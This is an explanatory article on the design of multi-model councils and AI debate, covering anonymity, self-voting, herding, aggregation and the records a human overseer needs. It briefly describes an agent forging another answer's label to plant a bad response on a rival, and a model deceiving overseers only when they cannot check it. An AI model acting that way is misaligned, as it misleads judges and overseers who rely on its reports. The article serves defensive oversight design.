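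Karpathy found the models "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own". This is weak evidence against self-preference, because a model that ranked four answers, including its own, at random would put another model's first 75% of the time. The models also consistently praised GPT-5.1, which Karpathy found too wordy, and hiding names can't correct a preference that the judges share.

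Later versions are designed differently. The table compares the original with Swarms, a framework for building groups of agents, and with a separate package also called *LLM Council*.

| Program | Models rank their own answer | Order of answers | What the chairman sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karpathy's original | Yes | Same for every judge | Names |
| Swarms | Yes | Shuffled | Names and the key to the letters |
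| *LLM Council* package | No | Shuffled separately for each judge | Letters only |

Another derivative, *LLM Council Core*, discards each model's vote for its own answer. A program that does this with rankings should also renumber the remaining places. If four answers are equally good and one model always ranks itself first, its rivals get places two to four on its ballot, an average of 3 instead of the 2.5 they would get if it ranked at random. Over three ballots, this worsens each rival's average by about 0.17 places, so the model still gains from ranking itself first even though that vote is discarded.

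### The problem behind each choice

The next table lists the main design choices, with one measured effect for each.

| Choice | Problem it addresses | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents answer before reading anything | Votes stop being independent | Reading all reports before voting cut one trading team's accuracy from 85% to 36% (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) |
| No "yours" label | Agents follow a peer because it is a peer | Qwen 32B took its peer's side in 80% of disagreements with labels and 51% without (Choi and colleagues) |
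| No model names | Self-voting and factions | GPT-5 voted for itself 88% of the time with names and 81% without (Tian and colleagues) |
| Fresh pseudonyms | Agents overreact to a peer's history | Llama 3 70B dropped 70% of its right answers when peers with a bad record agreed (Weng and colleagues) |
| Shuffled order | Position affects the verdict | Speaking order changed accuracy by up to 8 points (Ji) |
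| Hidden vote counts | Herding | The first answer to get a vote won 68% of the time with a visible tally and 54% without (Tian and colleagues) |
| Rewording by an outside model | Judges favour their own style | One measure of self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 8B (Chen and colleagues) |
| Aggregator keeps the names | Weak models count as much as strong ones | In theory, the best weights raise accuracy from 79% to 90% for voters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time |

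These effects come from different tasks and models, so a designer can't add them up. Several are also effects on how agents behave rather than on how often the group is right. The case for independent first answers is the strongest, because they also preserve evidence the aggregator can use later.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend a similar division. Agents would see only descriptions of abilities relevant to the task, while the program that runs the group would keep the providers' names for "routing, calibration, debugging, and accountability". But the descriptions could themselves create factions. If two of four agents are tagged "strong at maths", they share a label, and in the same researchers' experiments even shared colours created factions. Information about what each agent has access to seems safer and more useful. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, teams did much better when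 the prompt listed which agent held which facts.

### A division of information

The table below is a reasonable starting point. It assumes the aggregator is an ordinary program. If a model writes the final answer, as the chairman does in LLM Council, it should see what the judge sees, because model names can sway it too.

| Information | Agents | Judge | Aggregator | Human overseer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
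| Arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the original wording |
| Which agent holds which documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which answer is the reader's own | No | Never judges its own | Yes | Yes |
| Model names and track records | No | Only after a first verdict | Yes | Yes, after a first reading |
| Confidence scores | No | No | Yes, corrected | Yes, corrected |
| Vote counts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
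| Pseudonyms | New for each question | New for each debate | Full key | Full key |
| Who operates each model | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the case of the infant with diarrhoea, two models chose B, one chose A and one chose D. Suppose the aggregator's records show that the two B models get 70% of similar questions right, the A model 90% and the D model 60%. If the models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the other three options, a vote from a model with accuracy p multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by:

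3p / (1 − p)

This gives 7 for each B vote, 27 for the A vote and 4.5 for the D vote. The two B votes multiply to 49. B then has a 60% chance of being right, A has 33%, D about 6% and C about 1%.

That is too uncertain to settle the question, so the program starts a discussion. It sends every agent one argument for each of A, B and D, in random order and without marking the agent's own answer. Because B gets only one argument, the agents can't tell that it had two votes. But the other argument for B goes unread, and it may have been the better one.

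Suppose the argument about lactose in the formula persuades the other two agents, and all four now vote for B. If the aggregator treated these as four independent votes, it would put the odds at about 6,000 to 1 for B over any other option. That is far too confident, because two of the agents switched after reading the same argument. The aggregator should start from the 60% and use past discussions to estimate how often such switches were right.

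The overseer can see from the record that the group began divided before voting unanimously, that its strongest model first chose A, and which argument preceded the change. If the case matters, the overseer can ask a doctor to check that argument.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Debate can also serve as scalable oversight, a way for people or weaker models to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this use. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which made the better case. Unlike agents in multi-agent debate, the two models try to win rather than reach agreement. Each is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge has to check only the disputed step.

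In an early demonstration, a classifier tried to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when they were chosen by two debaters arguing for different digits. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. Model judges answered 76% of questions about the story correctly with the debate and 48% without it. Human judges answered 88% correctly with the debate and 60% without it.

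Debate is less reliable when the judge already has the same material as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer alone on such tasks and found mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debate helped people judge disputed COVID-19 claims better than advice from a single model did.

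In the main debates run by Khan and colleagues, both debaters were copies of one model, so a name would not have helped the judge choose between them. Names become informative when a stronger model argues against a weaker one. Suppose the program assigns the sides at random, and the stronger model looks more convincing 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The chance that the more convincing debater is right is then:

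- If it is the stronger model: 80 / (80 + 50) ≈ 62%
- If it is the weaker model: 50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71%
- If the judge doesn't know which it is: 65%

A judge who knows the models' names should therefore be slightly harder to persuade when the stronger model wins the exchange, and this can change the verdict. If the judge initially leaned 5 to 3 against the stronger model's answer, a win by that model should be enough to change the judge's mind when the names are hidden, but not quite enough when the judge knows them.

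Real judges may instead trust the stronger model more, just as the models tested by Soffer and colleagues gave in more often to peers with an unverified safety credential. So names could make real judges worse even if they would help an ideal one. An experiment could test this by running the same debates with true names, swapped names and no names.

If debaters choose their own sides, a model's good track record is direct evidence for the side it chose. But oversight by debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so the record has to come from easier questions whose answers people can check. A model that deceives people only when they can't catch it would have an excellent record on those. Relying on track records would also defeat the purpose of the debate, which is to avoid having to take a model's word.

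A sensible compromise is to have the judge give one verdict before seeing the models' names and a second after. If the two often differ, reputation is affecting the outcome, and the overseer can check whether the changes improve accuracy on questions with known answers. The judge still needs to know which statements come from the same debater to notice when a debater contradicts itself, so "Debater A" should mean the same model throughout a debate.

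### What the overseer's record should contain

If the panel approves a dangerous plan, a human overseer has to find out which model proposed it, whether the others checked it, and whether one operator controlled several of the models. An agent can assess the plan without knowing any of this.

The record should list the model version and operator behind each message, the exact prompts, the original and reworded text, and every vote and confidence score. It also has to show what each reader saw. In the *LLM Council* package, "Response A" can be a different answer for each judge, so the program stores a separate key for each judge. Without those keys, no one could interpret a complaint about Response A. Agents shouldn't have access to the record, because it would reveal which model wrote each message.

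Overseers can also be swayed by reputations, as the experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper shows, so they should read the arguments before they see the names. Nous, another agent framework, describes a council design that follows a similar order, ranking answers anonymously and then restoring the names for the user.

Bias is hard to detect from the record of one deliberation. *LLM Council Core* can flag a session if the correlation between the length of answers and their scores is beyond ±0.3. With four answers, this would happen about 70% of the time even if length and score were unrelated and normally distributed. According to the project's documentation, such checks are weak for single sessions, and a full analysis is allowed only after 50 sessions. Detecting favouritism therefore requires a record that follows each model across many questions, which the agents should not have.

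### What hiding names costs

If agents get new pseudonyms in every round, an agent can't ask the author of an earlier claim to defend it. Keeping pseudonyms for a whole question and replacing them for the next mostly avoids this problem. Tian and colleagues took a similar approach, with numbered agents that remembered nothing from earlier questions. In one of their debates about the distance to a quasar, Claude first calculated 6 billion parsecs. Without knowing which models the other agents were, it noticed that they disagreed, rechecked its work and found the right answer, 8 billion.

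Anonymity also makes debugging harder. If a program mixes up its keys, it will credit one model's good answers to another and give the wrong model more weight, but the transcripts will still look normal. A designer can test for this by planting an answer with a known author and checking that the record lists the right author.

Agents may also reveal their identities in what they write. A model might name its developer, refer to "my answer last round" or mention the role in its prompt. In the games run by Del Giudice and colleagues, agents named model families only when the labels were visible, so leaving an agent's own label out of its prompt may prevent much of this. Agents can also forge labels. An answer could include the line "Response B", followed by a deliberately bad answer that judges might attribute to a rival. The *LLM Council* package guards against this by enclosing each answer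 in tags that contain a random code, which the model can't access when it writes.

Style is harder to hide. *LLM Council Core* can have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral style, but this adds a step and may introduce an error. Before adding it, a designer can train a program to guess which of the four models wrote each answer. If the program is right much more than 25% of the time, the agents may also be able to identify the models.
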